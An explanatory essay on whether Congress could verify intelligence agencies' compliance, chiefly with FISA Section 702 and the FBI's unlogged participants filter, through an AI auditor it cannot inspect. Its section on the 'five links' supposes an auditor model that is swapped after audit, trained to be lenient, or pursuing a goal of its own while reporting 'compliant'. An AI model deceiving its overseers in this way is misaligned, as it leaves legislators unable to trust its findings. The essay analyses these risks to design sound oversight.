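# Could a legislature verify intelligence agency compliance using an AI auditor it cannot inspect?

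## What the auditor would do, and what "cannot inspect" means

In legislative oversight of intelligence, an elected legislature checks that its country's intelligence agencies obey the law, spend public money as the legislature intended and do their job competently. In the United States, this falls mainly to two congressional committees, one in the House of Representatives and one in the Senate. The request for the National Intelligence Program, the main US intelligence budget, was $81.9 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Nearly all the detail behind that figure is classified. Newspapers and voters can watch a transport department from outside, but they mostly depend on the committees for information about intelligence agencies.

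One proposal for helping the committees is an AI auditor, a model that reads an agency's classified records and passes on only compliance findings, which state whether the agency kept a given rule in a given set of records. The overseer (the legislature, or the committee, office or staff acting for it) would see only these findings, and would be relying on a model it may be unable to examine.

### Section 702 as an example

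Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a good test case because the government has published many of its rules but keeps the records secret. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners it reasonably believes are outside the United States, without a separate warrant for each person. Analysts choose a target and then a "selector" the target uses, such as an email address or phone number, and US communications companies must hand over the associated communications. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024 (*Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026).

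Some of those targets write to Americans, so Americans' messages end up in the agencies' databases too. The most contested step is the US-person query, in which an official searches the stored data for an American's name, number or address. An agency may run one only if the search is reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, with narrow exceptions for the FBI. Since 2024 the law has also required FBI staff to write down a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, shows the FBI's US-person queries falling from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rising to 7,413 in 2025. These counts do not show how many of the searches broke the rules.

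Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, but collection continues. The secret FISA court approves the programme once a year, and the law allows collection until the latest approval expires (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that this approval expires on 17 March 2027 and that Congress was still divided over renewal in late November.

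### Why the committees cannot simply read the files

Few people in Congress may see classified intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). A House member may have no more than two personal staff with security clearances, and neither may have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category that covers much intelligence material. A senator may also have two cleared personal staff, or three if the senator sits on certain committees. The intelligence committees clear their own staff separately. A House member who is not on the House intelligence committee can ask to see its classified holdings, and the committee may provide all of them, provide some of them, offer a briefing instead, or refuse.

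The people allowed to look are short of time. The House committee had 33 staff in 2016 to oversee 17 agencies, according to The Intercept's *Congress to Get More Money to Scrutinize Government Surveillance and Spies* (2017). *Congress Must Strengthen National Security Oversight* (2019), by the watchdog group POGO, noted that the committee's Democratic chairman and its senior Republican both considered their resources badly inadequate. Both the staff figure and the complaint are now several years old. The agencies must write a factual explanation for every selector they put under collection. If a reader spent ten minutes on one explanation for each target in 2025, reading them would take about 58,000 hours, or 29 years of full-time work. Justice Department lawyers review every targeting decision by the National Security Agency (NSA), but they work for the executive branch, and Congress receives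 only their reports.

The executive also controls much of what Congress sees. The agency that produces a piece of information decides how highly to classify it. For especially sensitive covert operations, the executive may bypass the full intelligence committees and notify only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two committees. The executive can also cut back what it shares at short notice. In June 2025 the White House decided to share less classified intelligence with Congress after an alleged leak. Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025) reported that this started a partisan fight over whether the administration was hiding something.

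The law professor Ashley Deeks, writing in Just Security, adds limited expertise and politics to the list of handicaps, and argues that the agencies' own adoption of AI is making matters worse. Deeks calls secret decisions that rely on opaque software a "double black box". OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) similarly calls manual review by small teams nearly impossible at machine speed. An AI auditor might reduce the secrecy somewhat, but it would add another opaque model.

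### One audit from start to finish

The auditor would be a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such a model takes in text and produces more text through a long calculation. The numbers used in that calculation, often many billions of them, are called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little to improve the model's output. Nobody writes them by hand or can tell what the model will do by reading them. A prompt is the written instruction the model receives for a particular task. The same weights can produce a lenient reviewer or a strict one, depending on the prompt.

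Suppose a committee wants to know whether the FBI obtained approval before each of its US-person queries in 2025. The committee and the FBI first agree on an audit plan that sets the question, the records, the prompt, the surrounding code and the answers the auditor may give. The records would be the query log, the written justifications and the timestamped approvals. The permitted answers might be "compliant", "not compliant" with a number of breaches, and "cannot tell".

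The records cannot leave the FBI's secure systems, so the model has to run there. This step is practical, since OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to deploy its models within the Defense Department's classified network, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gives Pentagon AI Model Access After Anthropic Dustup* (2026). Technicians load the model on a computer, perhaps inside a secure enclave, a part of the machine whose contents its operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The model goes through the queries one at a time, a program adds up the results, and the computer releases the permitted answer to the committee. If the answer is "not compliant: 41", the committee can call a hearing, demand the 41 files or change the law. If the answer is "compliant", the committee will probably move on.

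The general technique predates this use. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how one party can run agreed code on its private data and show a second party only the result, while still letting the second party confirm that the right code ran on the right data. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have run a demonstration of this kind. The participants inspected the code together before running it on private data from more than one organisation.

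### Three things an overseer may be unable to inspect

The model's weights are the most obvious thing a legislature might be unable to inspect. The company that trained the model will usually want to keep them secret, since anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it or pass it on. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues list commercial advantage and the fear of misuse among the reasons for holding models back in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Outside evaluators generally get what Harack calls "black box" access, meaning they can put questions to a model and read its replies. An agency might also have its own reason for secrecy, because if it trained the model further on classified files, traces of those files could survive in the weights, and it could then classify the weights as well.

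Prompts and code are different because a person can read them, so if the overseer can't see them, someone has decided to withhold them. The vendor may treat its standing instructions to the model as a trade secret. The agency may say that a prompt explaining how to recognise a proper foreign intelligence purpose reveals how its analysts work. There is also a reasonable argument for keeping parts of the prompt from the agency. Harack points out that a party that knows the details of a test in advance can "teach to the test", passing it while defeating its purpose. An FBI office that knew exactly which phrases satisfied the auditor could put them into every justification. The overseer may therefore want to keep the prompt from the agency, but the prompt has to run on the agency's own computers, and the agency will want to read everything that runs there.

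The legislature also cannot inspect the records or the auditor's reasoning about them, which the design is meant to keep secret. A useful explanation of a finding has to mention the facts behind it, so the explanation is as secret as the file. An overseer with full access to the weights and the prompt could still see only the word "compliant", and not what produced it. Cleared committee staff might open a few files and compare them with the auditor's conclusions, but a legislature with no cleared staff could not.

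These cases call for different remedies. A contract can require a vendor to disclose its code, and a statute can give a committee the right to read prompts. Neither would make the weights intelligible, and opening all the records would remove the need for an auditor to keep them secret.

### Five links behind the word "compliant"

The overseer can rely on a finding of "compliant" only if five conditions hold. The auditor must have answered the right question and used complete records. The model that ran must be the one both sides agreed on, and its judgement must be sound and honest. The report must reach the overseer unaltered.

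An auditor's finding depends on the question it is asked. The FBI could have a written justification and a timely approval for all 7,413 queries even if many had no real prospect of retrieving foreign intelligence. An auditor that checked only for paperwork would correctly report full compliance with the paperwork rule, and a hurried legislator might conclude that the searches were lawful.

The auditor cannot make up for missing records by reading the rest carefully. If some searches ran on a system that keeps no log, or if someone removed damaging entries beforehand, the auditor would be judging a sample chosen by the agency.

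A substituted model is harder to notice. Bluemke and colleagues describe an "edit problem", in which whoever holds a piece of information can change it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. Their example is a model that someone modifies after it passes an audit. An agency that runs the auditor on its own computers could, in principle, swap in a version that flags fewer breaches or add a line to the prompt. The auditor's output has the same problem, since someone could change a report of 41 breaches to a report of none before it reaches the committee.

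That leaves the model's judgement, which can fail by accident, as when the model misreads an abbreviation or accepts a vague justification that a lawyer would reject. It can also fail because somebody trained the model to be lenient towards the agency, or because the model is pursuing a goal of its own. The committee cannot tell these failures apart, because in each case the model reports "compliant".

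If any one of the five links fails, a finding of "compliant" is no longer evidence that the agency obeyed the law, although it may have done so. Strength in the other links does not compensate, since even a perfect model cannot produce a reliable finding from doctored records. Small doubts about each link also add up. An overseer who was 95 per cent sure of each link, and who thought that they failed independently, could be only about 77 per cent sure that all five held. A finding of "not compliant" is easier to check, because it points to particular files that somebody with a clearance can open, whereas a false "compliant" gives nobody a reason to look.

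### If an agency refuses the check

*Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, an essay that counts companies and governments as machines, gives a legislature a reason to treat some refusals to be audited as evidence against an agency. Its premise is that institutions do not have the right to privacy that people have, and may keep a secret only for a legitimate reason, such as protecting an intelligence source. If a check demonstrably reveals nothing that an institution has a legitimate reason to withhold, the institution has no good reason to refuse it, and the essay calls a refusal a confession. One of its examples is a government that says its surveillance targets only the suspects named in warrants, then blocks a check that could confirm this without exposing its sources. Another is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which ignored a cryptographic method for proving that it held its customers'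 money and was found, when it collapsed in 2022, to have spent billions of it.

The argument depends almost entirely on the word "demonstrably". One reader of the essay objects in a comment that a sufficiently suspicious organisation will see any outsider with access to its systems as a security risk, and that the people proposing the check often have to show that the risk is worth taking. They cannot yet show this for intelligence records. Harack, who favours such checks, thinks current hardware protection is probably good enough for commercial models but does not assume that it would keep state secrets safe from a determined great power. Another commenter doubts that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could handle the essay's surveillance example at all, because it involves far too much data. An agency can therefore give an honest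 reason for turning down an AI auditor today.

FTX is also weaker evidence than it seems, because how much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent institutions refuse too. Suppose a committee puts the chance of serious violations at 20 per cent and expects a guilty agency to refuse the audit 95 per cent of the time. If innocent agencies would refuse 80 per cent of the time, out of habit or caution, a refusal raises the committee's estimate only to 23 per cent. If they would refuse 5 per cent of the time, it raises the estimate to 83 per cent. Intelligence agencies are secretive by profession, so the first case is probably closer to the truth, at least until some agencies have accepted such audits without harm. The essay's weaker claim, that the warning sign is an institution's refusal even to help build a check it could accept, holds up better. A committee can test for that now by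 asking the agency what design it would accept.

The other reply is that someone must verify the verifier. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem: a body set up to oversee secret information also holds that information, so it must itself be overseen. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* acknowledges this and proposes several layers of protection, including published code that both sides can audit, independent mechanisms that an attacker would have to defeat together, and physical or cryptographic seals that show tampering. This works well for ordinary software, because two parties that distrust each other can read the same program line by line until they agree on what it does. An AI auditor is only partly software of that kind. Both sides could read all the code around the model and confirm that it ran as agreed, but still not know how the model's weights would lead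 it to judge a borderline query.

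## What the FISA court shows about checking compliance in secret

The United States already has a body that reads secret surveillance records and releases little more than its conclusions. The judges of the FISA court meet in closed session, review classified submissions from the executive branch and decide each year whether Section 702 surveillance may continue. They can demand explanations, refuse approval and impose conditions, which an AI auditor probably could not do. They also write out their reasons, which the government usually publishes months later with the sensitive parts blacked out. Even so, the FBI ran a kind of search for about ten years that nobody counted or checked, and the judges did not catch the problem because no evidence of it had reached them.

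### How the judges find out what the agencies did

Each annual review starts with "certifications", in which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence set out the kinds of foreign intelligence they want to collect. The current four cover foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade. Each comes with rules on whom the agencies may target, what they may keep and share about Americans, and when staff may search the stored data. The judge approves the certifications and rules if they satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Otherwise the judge orders the government to correct them.

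The proceedings are one-sided, since the people under surveillance do not know about the case and have no lawyer in it. A judge can appoint amici curiae, outside lawyers who advise on the government's request. The 2024 law that last renewed Section 702 made this the default for the annual review, unless the judge decides that amici would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which approved the programme that March, names two amici, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo. The judge chose the questions they would address, which concerned intelligence on drug trafficking and whether the rules protected Americans well enough, given how broadly the government defined such intelligence. None concerned the software that FBI staff used for their searches.

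The judges sometimes rule against the government. In February 2025 the same judge found that parts of the search and retention rules for the new drug certification failed to meet the requirements of the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The court approved a new certification in April, according to ODNI. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), the court ruled in 2018 that the FBI's search rules, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, citing repeated improper searches and inadequate records.

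Rulings like these depend on somebody telling the judge what happened. The judge looks at the agencies' past conduct to decide whether they are likely to follow their rules. Most of the evidence comes from the agencies themselves and the Justice Department lawyers who oversee them, through notices about particular violations and quarterly compliance reports. The 2025 opinion says the court "continuously monitors compliance incidents reported to it" and "does not hesitate" to seek more information when it has concerns. The court seeks that information from the government.

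In a dispute over an NSA system, a FISA court judge found a gap in the government's argument but had to rely on the government for the facts to fill it. NSA analysts could search Section 702 data using identifiers that the agency had selected under a presidential order with a broader definition of foreign intelligence. Nobody confirmed that each search met the Section 702 standard. The judge called the government's first response insufficient and told it to consider suspending the practice. In December 2024 the government replied that internal policies kept the searches within the law. The judge did not think the information provided fully supported that conclusion, and ordered another report by May 2025.

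The reporting can also break down. In August 2024 the NSA began moving its compliance reports to a new system, and late notices about targets who turned out to be Americans or in the United States rose from 63 in one quarter to 889 in the next. A coding error in a 2020 software update at the FBI stopped the automatic deletion of some emails and chats. The FBI kept about 72 million items too long, and its staff opened 130,514 of them after the deletion date. In both cases the court had to rely on the agency's own count of what had gone wrong.

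The 2024 law also gave some members of Congress and their staff the right to attend the court's proceedings. Current procedures limit this attendance, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog agency inside the executive branch. Even a legislator who could attend every proceeding would learn how the judge tested the government's account, but would have no separate way to check that account against the records.

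### The filter that left no trace

FBI staff search Section 702 messages through a system whose name the government redacted from the published opinion. From 2014 this system included a "participants filter". Suppose an analyst searched for a foreign target's email address and got back 900 messages. The filter could list the people who had been in touch with the target and how many times each appeared. The analyst could then pick one person and see only that person's messages. If the person was American, this worked much like a US-person query, at least for messages exchanged with that target.

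The FBI regarded using the filter as sorting results the analyst already had, not as running a new search. The software therefore did not require a written justification or a supervisor's approval, and it did not record each use. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board points out that the filter is older than the 2018 law that first defined a "query" and required records of US-person search terms. The filter did not change after that law passed.

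Justice Department lawyers raised the problem in August 2024, during a review of an FBI field office. The FISA court mentioned the filter in a footnote to its September 2024 opinion, and the judge ordered the government to report on whether using it counted as a query. The government reported on 7 February 2025 that when an analyst chose a participant, the software ran a new search of the raw data, using that participant's account as the search term. To the analyst, this looked like sorting, which the law treats differently from a search.

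The FBI switched the filter off that month on the Justice Department's instructions. It later rebuilt the filter so that each use would bring up the standard prompts and leave a record. The Justice Department decided the new version followed the rules, and the FBI switched it back on during 2025. The department told the court.

Nobody knows how many of the earlier searches were improper. The Justice Department told the court it had no access to historical data that would settle the question. It thought most of the searches, though not necessarily all, would have met the legal standard, because each one narrowed a search that an analyst had already justified. The oversight board's staff similarly judged that the privacy risk was minimal, since the filter almost always returned messages already in the first set of results.

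They have a point, because an analyst who may read all 900 messages gains no new access by looking at 12 of them. But the original justification was for searching on the foreign target, and the law has separate rules for US-person queries because singling out an American is a different act. The filter also made it much easier to single out Americans by providing a ready-made list of names. The department's investigation found no affirmative evidence that staff had used the filter to search an American's messages improperly, but this is only weak reassurance because the system had not kept the records most likely to show such a search.

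An AI auditor that read only the query logs would have missed the filter searches, because they were not in the logs. If a committee had installed one in 2023 to check whether every US-person query had a proper justification, the auditor could have read every entry correctly, caught the bad justifications and reported a compliance rate that was accurate only for the logged queries.

Human reviewers were already doing much the same job. Since April 2024 the Justice Department has had to audit every search that FBI staff identify as a US-person query, not just a sample. Its lawyers, who are trained and have security clearances, go through the FBI's logs each week and check the search term, date, analyst and written justification. But they could not use the logs to find a search that the software had never recorded.

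An auditor with wider access could have compared the searches the database actually ran with those in the query log, or read the software's documentation alongside the legal definition of a query. A capable model might have detected the mismatch this way well before 2024. But the overseer would have had to ask whether every search left a log entry, as well as whether every log entry was lawful. It would also have needed a way to prove that the records were complete, which has its own technical methods.

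### Where the compliance figures come from

The oversight board's report came out on 2 April 2026, while Congress was debating whether to renew Section 702. It says that 98.5 per cent of the FBI's US-person queries between April and November 2024 followed the rules, and that the number of such queries fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, a drop of about 87 per cent. The staff concluded that the 2024 reforms were working but warned that the data were still limited.

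The board normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business, but it had only one, so its staff published the report without a vote. Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) observed that the report's concern about too few searches was notable for a watchdog that had historically focused on misuse.

A more basic limitation of the 98.5 per cent figure is that it covers only the queries the FBI logged. The filter was switched on throughout the period, but the FBI was not recording its use, so the figure excludes filter searches. The board's staff took the figure from a Justice Department report. A government fact sheet, ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a slightly higher rate of 98.9 per cent, but states that it covers "FBI-identified" queries that the Justice Department had reviewed. The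 FISA court's 2025 opinion has two more figures, and all four come from the same reviewers.

| Share that broke the rules | Searches covered | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% of 19,364 | Reviews of 17 FBI field divisions, August 2023 to October 2024 | Justice Department |
| 0.66% of about 4,732 | Searches that FBI staff marked as US-person queries, in notices to the court up to March 2025 | Justice Department |
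| 1.5% | US-person queries, April to November 2024 | Justice Department |
| 1.1% | "FBI-identified" US-person queries, in a fact sheet from March 2026 | Justice Department |

The rates probably differ in part because the first two count only searches that failed the basic legal test for a query, while the third covers all of the FBI's querying procedures. A single office can also do much worse than the average. In one of the 17 field divisions, 46 of the 396 searches reviewed (nearly 12 per cent) failed the test.

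The oversight board's staff say that their assessment is consistent with those of the FISA court and the inspector general. Their agreement is limited reassurance because all three looked at largely the same evidence. The court relied on the Justice Department's reviews. The inspector general interviewed 26 people and collected many documents, but the finding that improper searches had fallen substantially also rests on the department's oversight reports. If Congress gave an AI auditor the same logs, the auditor could catch mistakes in the department's legal judgements, but could not show whether searches were missing from the logs.

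Mislabelling is another weakness, because the audit of every US-person query starts with the searches that FBI staff have marked as being about Americans. A quarterly report in December 2024 listed 2,275 US-person queries and 56 searches that staff had wrongly marked as not involving a US person. The judge concluded that the FBI still needed to improve these records. An AI auditor could help by also checking the unmarked searches, which would be tedious for a small team of lawyers. It would still sometimes need outside information to tell whether an email address belonged to an American.

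The fall in the number of searches is also hard to interpret. The reforms may have discouraged unnecessary searches, as the board's staff believe, but officials also told them about paperwork, fatigue from constant audits and fear of punishment for mistakes, any of which might have deterred necessary searches. Some searches may also have gone uncounted, because until February 2025 an analyst could use the filter to pull out an American's exchanges with a target without adding to the official count. There is no evidence that analysts switched to the filter to avoid the rules, but there are no usage records that could rule it out. The count rose by about a third in 2025, perhaps partly because the FBI began counting filter searches.

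Outside commentators disagree about how reassuring the FBI's compliance record is. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, welcomed the high compliance rate in the board's report and thought the report had demystified the argument over the filter, whose use the FBI now records. Two critics were responding instead to a FISA court ruling of March 2026 that objected to filtering tools. Demand Progress (2026), a campaign group that wants tighter limits on surveillance, stressed that the government had kept no audit trail for the searches in that ruling, "which means we will likely never fully understand what happened here". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points to earlier abuses, including baseless searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The blog has good reason to think that the FBI's recorded searches have improved, but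 a compliance rate calculated from logs does not cover the unrecorded searches that concern Demand Progress.

With only a year of searches to examine since the reforms, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General would not conclude that the FBI's problems were entirely in the past. It also found that the FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacant posts and that the bureau planned to fold it into another division. Many witnesses complained that the main search system made improper queries harder to prevent. A separate government study in May 2025 found that the FBI lacked the resources to achieve near-real-time monitoring of its compliance within a year. Any AI auditor would depend on these same systems.

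### The opinion that Congress cannot discuss

Filters came up again in the court's next annual review. On 17 March 2026 a FISA court judge approved Section 702 surveillance for another year, but objected to tools that several agencies used to sift the raw data. The opinion is still classified, so the public knows about it mainly through leaks and politicians' statements. The American Prospect (2026) credits The New York Times with revealing the objection on 9 April. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* also cites an unnamed source who said the judge had concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm the Times's report that the court had ordered the agencies to redesign the tools. According to government talking points that Nextgov/FCW obtained, the White House had until 16 April to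 appeal or fix the problems.

The oversight board's report, published 16 days after this ruling, examined rules that the court had approved in 2025 and presented the FBI's filter as a problem that the bureau had solved. The public record does not show whether the judge's objection in 2026 covered the rebuilt FBI filter, other agencies' tools or both. Secrecy has even caused confusion about which ruling people are discussing. According to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), some reporters wrongly linked the March opinion to Senator Ron Wyden's warning about secret law, which concerned a different classified opinion.

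The Justice Department gave Congress the March opinion in April. At the end of that month, the Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote to the executive branch that they expected a public version within 15 days, in time to inform the Senate's debate on renewal. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, reproduces their letter. Demand Progress noted that no public version appeared within the 15 days.

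The executive then missed a legal deadline to declassify the opinion. *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the deadline was 13 September and that Attorney General Todd Blanche had promised to meet it. On 26 October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff wrote to Blanche and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, arguing that lawmakers "must be able to discuss these abuses openly" while they decide the programme's future. A coalition of civil liberties groups urged Congress not to renew Section 702 while the administration withheld the opinion. The previous year, the government published the court's March opinion on 12 September, just within six months.

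On 24 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued ODNI for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act, after ODNI failed to respond to its request in October. There is no sign yet of when the opinion might come out.

In this case a judge found a problem and Congress received the ruling within weeks, but members could not debate its contents in public or show them to voters. An AI auditor's findings could be restricted in the same way, since the executive could classify even a single line sent to a committee, such as "not compliant: 41". A law setting up the auditor would therefore need to specify who may publish its findings and when. The missed September deadline suggests that a statutory date is not enough unless there are consequences when the government ignores it. The coalition's proposal to make renewal depend on publication would at least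 give the executive a reason to comply.

### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702 ceased to be law on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues under the FISA court's March approval. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the government's instructions to communications companies also stay in force until they expire, and that the old law still applies to those instructions. The court therefore keeps its oversight role for now. Companies can challenge the instructions before the court, and the court can hold them in contempt if they disobey an order to comply.

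Supporters of the programme want to renew it before the newly elected Congress takes office in January 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan by Senator Mike Rounds to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants to act quickly, because he expects the next Congress to pass a very different version. When EPIC sued in late November, the programme's only legal basis was still the classified March opinion and its accompanying order. No renewal had been reported by early December.

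If Congress does nothing before the order expires in March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target of this kind of surveillance, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would give judges more to examine in each case, but the executive may look for a way around the requirement. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to identify other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. If the surveillance continued under such an executive order, an auditor that checked only for compliance with Section 702 could correctly report no violations.

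## Who owns the auditor and what it may demand

Whoever owns an AI auditor has to sign the contract, negotiate the audit plan, demand the records and receive the findings. The owner's legal powers determine how much the auditor can read and how easily the executive can stop it. In the United States, the official with the strongest right to intelligence records works inside the executive branch, while the audit agency that works for Congress has very little access to records of intelligence work.

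| Possible owner | Who appoints and removes its head | What it may demand | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committee staff | Party leaders choose the members; the committee hires and dismisses its staff | Information on all intelligence activities, by subpoena if necessary | The executive, by withholding or delaying |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The President nominates and the Senate confirms; only Congress can remove | Records of most federal programmes, but few about core intelligence work | The head of each intelligence agency |
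| Inspector General of the Intelligence Community | The President appoints with the Senate's consent, and can remove | All records of programmes under the Director of National Intelligence | The Director of National Intelligence |
| FISA court | The Chief Justice picks sitting federal judges, whom only impeachment can remove from the bench | Information relevant to the cases before it | The government, by failing to report a problem |
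| A new body | Whatever Congress writes into the law | Whatever Congress writes into the law | The President, by vetoing the bill |

### An inspector general with a right to everything

Inspectors general are officials inside government departments who look for waste, abuse and illegality. One of them covers the whole intelligence community. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* section gives this official direct access to all records about programmes that the Director of National Intelligence is responsible for. An agency can't refuse merely because a file is highly classified. The inspector general may also pay private firms for audit work, so the office could probably hire an AI auditor without a new law if Congress supplied the money.

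The same statute lets the director forbid the inspector general to start, continue or finish any audit if the director decides this is necessary to protect vital national security interests. Within seven days, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a statement of reasons, and the inspector general may send comments on it. The committees would know that an audit had stopped, but the statute gives them no power to restart it.

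The inspector general cannot subpoena a government agency. If an agency withholds an important document and every alternative fails, the inspector general must tell the committees immediately. The inspector general must also certify in each twice-yearly report whether the office had full and direct access to the information it needed.

The latest *Semiannual Report* (2026) from the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, which covers the six months to March 2026, says that the office has no technical means of reaching most records held outside the director's own organisation, despite its legal right to them. It often has to request them through parts of the agencies that are close to the people under investigation, or even led by them. The office complained of substantive delays and asked for secure systems that would give it direct access. An AI auditor in this office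 would have the same legal right but no connection to the computers that hold these records.

Lawyers can also narrow a right to "all" records. In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that inspectors general were not always entitled to wiretap records, grand jury material or credit reports. The Intercept reported that the department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, then told senators that the FBI had just handed over redacted records for a review of its use of a bulk telephone surveillance law. Congress overrode the opinion with a new statute, but not until December 2016.

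The President can remove the inspector general after giving the intelligence committees 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. The notice gives Congress time to object but no way to prevent the dismissal. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general across the government by June 2026.

Findings also reach Congress through the director, sometimes slowly. The inspector general must report a particularly serious problem to the director at once, and the director has seven days to pass it on. Less serious problems can wait for the twice-yearly report. If the auditor found an ordinary breach on 1 October, the inspector general could report it to the director on 30 April and the director could send it to the committees on 30 May, almost eight months after the auditor found it.

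### Four decades of resistance to GAO

GAO is Congress's audit agency. The President nominates its head, the Comptroller General, typically from at least three names proposed by a commission of ten congressional leaders, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. The appointment lasts 15 years and is not renewable, as GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General* explains. An agency that dislikes an audit therefore cannot have the auditor sacked. GAO also has staff who could do the work. Kel McClanahan, a lawyer who campaigns for GAO to have more access, told Congress in 2022 that GAO had more employees cleared for the most sensitive intelligence than the two intelligence committees had staff.

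The intelligence agencies have mostly kept GAO out. *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* (McClanahan, 2022) describes a failed 1987 bill in which Congressman Leon Panetta tried to confirm GAO's authority over the CIA. The following year, GAO began to examine whether US foreign policy took enough account of crimes by senior foreign officials. The Office of Legal Counsel replied that Congress had made the intelligence committees its only route to confidential intelligence, which excluded GAO.

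Congress tried again in 2010 to reaffirm GAO's powers, this time in the annual intelligence bill. The White House budget director, Peter Orszag, warned that the President's advisers would recommend a veto. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Admin Threatens Veto Over GAO Role in Intel Oversight*, Orszag argued that the change would alter the "long-standing relationship and information flow" between the agencies and the intelligence committees. GAO's acting head, Gene Dodaro, replied that neither the statute nor its history supported the White House's reading, and that the agencies' resistance had greatly impeded GAO's work for those same committees. Congress settled for a law requiring the Director of National Intelligence to write the rules on GAO's access.

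The resulting directive, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), directs agencies to cooperate with GAO. It forbids blanket refusals and requires agencies to explain any refusal in writing, but it leaves each decision to the head of the agency. Under the directive, agencies should generally not give GAO information for a review of intelligence collection, analysis, counterintelligence or funding if the intelligence committees already oversee the matter. An audit of the FBI's US-person queries would almost certainly fall under this exclusion.

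A CIA regulation from the same year applies these limits even when an intelligence committee has asked GAO to investigate. The CIA sends the restricted material directly to the committee and tells GAO it has done so. This is better than a refusal because Congress receives the information, but the material goes to the office with the fewest people to read it, and the auditors the committee chose never see it.

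GAO has made some progress under the directive. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) credits the directive with reviving GAO's role, and points to a Senate hearing on the agencies' use of contractors. Dodaro told Congress in 2018 that GAO had been able to look at facilities and contract management. Audits of these subjects are useful, but they are very different from checking whether a search of Americans' messages was lawful.

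An AI auditor would weaken one part of the executive's case. The argument in 1988 and 2010 was largely about who in Congress may receive secret information. If GAO ran an auditor that sent findings only to the intelligence committees, GAO's staff would not need to read the files, so the agencies could no longer object that hundreds of auditors would be reading about their sources. They could still object that GAO technicians would be working on their most sensitive computers, and that even a one-line finding can disclose something secret.

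GAO is in a poor position to press the point. It has had only an acting head, Orice Williams Brown, since December 2025. The White House budget office maintains that GAO has no authority over the executive branch, and David Walker, a former Comptroller General, described the executive as "at war with GAO" in Roll Call's *GAO chief's pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025). An AI auditor would need staff from GAO's technology group, but Brown has told lawmakers that funding fights and retirements hit that group particularly hard, according to FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*.

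### The committees, the court or something new

If the intelligence committees owned the auditor, they would receive findings without going through the director and could question officials about them the same week. But control of a committee changes with elections, and a chair from the President's party could narrow the auditor's questions or withhold an awkward finding. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the auditor to send each finding to the chair and the senior minority member at the same time.

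The FISA court's judges have the most secure positions and the narrowest job. They can attach reporting conditions to a surveillance programme, so perhaps they could also require an AI audit as a condition of approval. But the findings would then belong to the court, and Congress could face the same delays in discussing them as it has with the March 2026 opinion. The court also has no say over spying that does not need its approval, including most surveillance of foreigners abroad under presidential orders.

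Congress could avoid all these inherited limits by creating a new body, but a new body can also fail through neglect, as the empty seats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board show.

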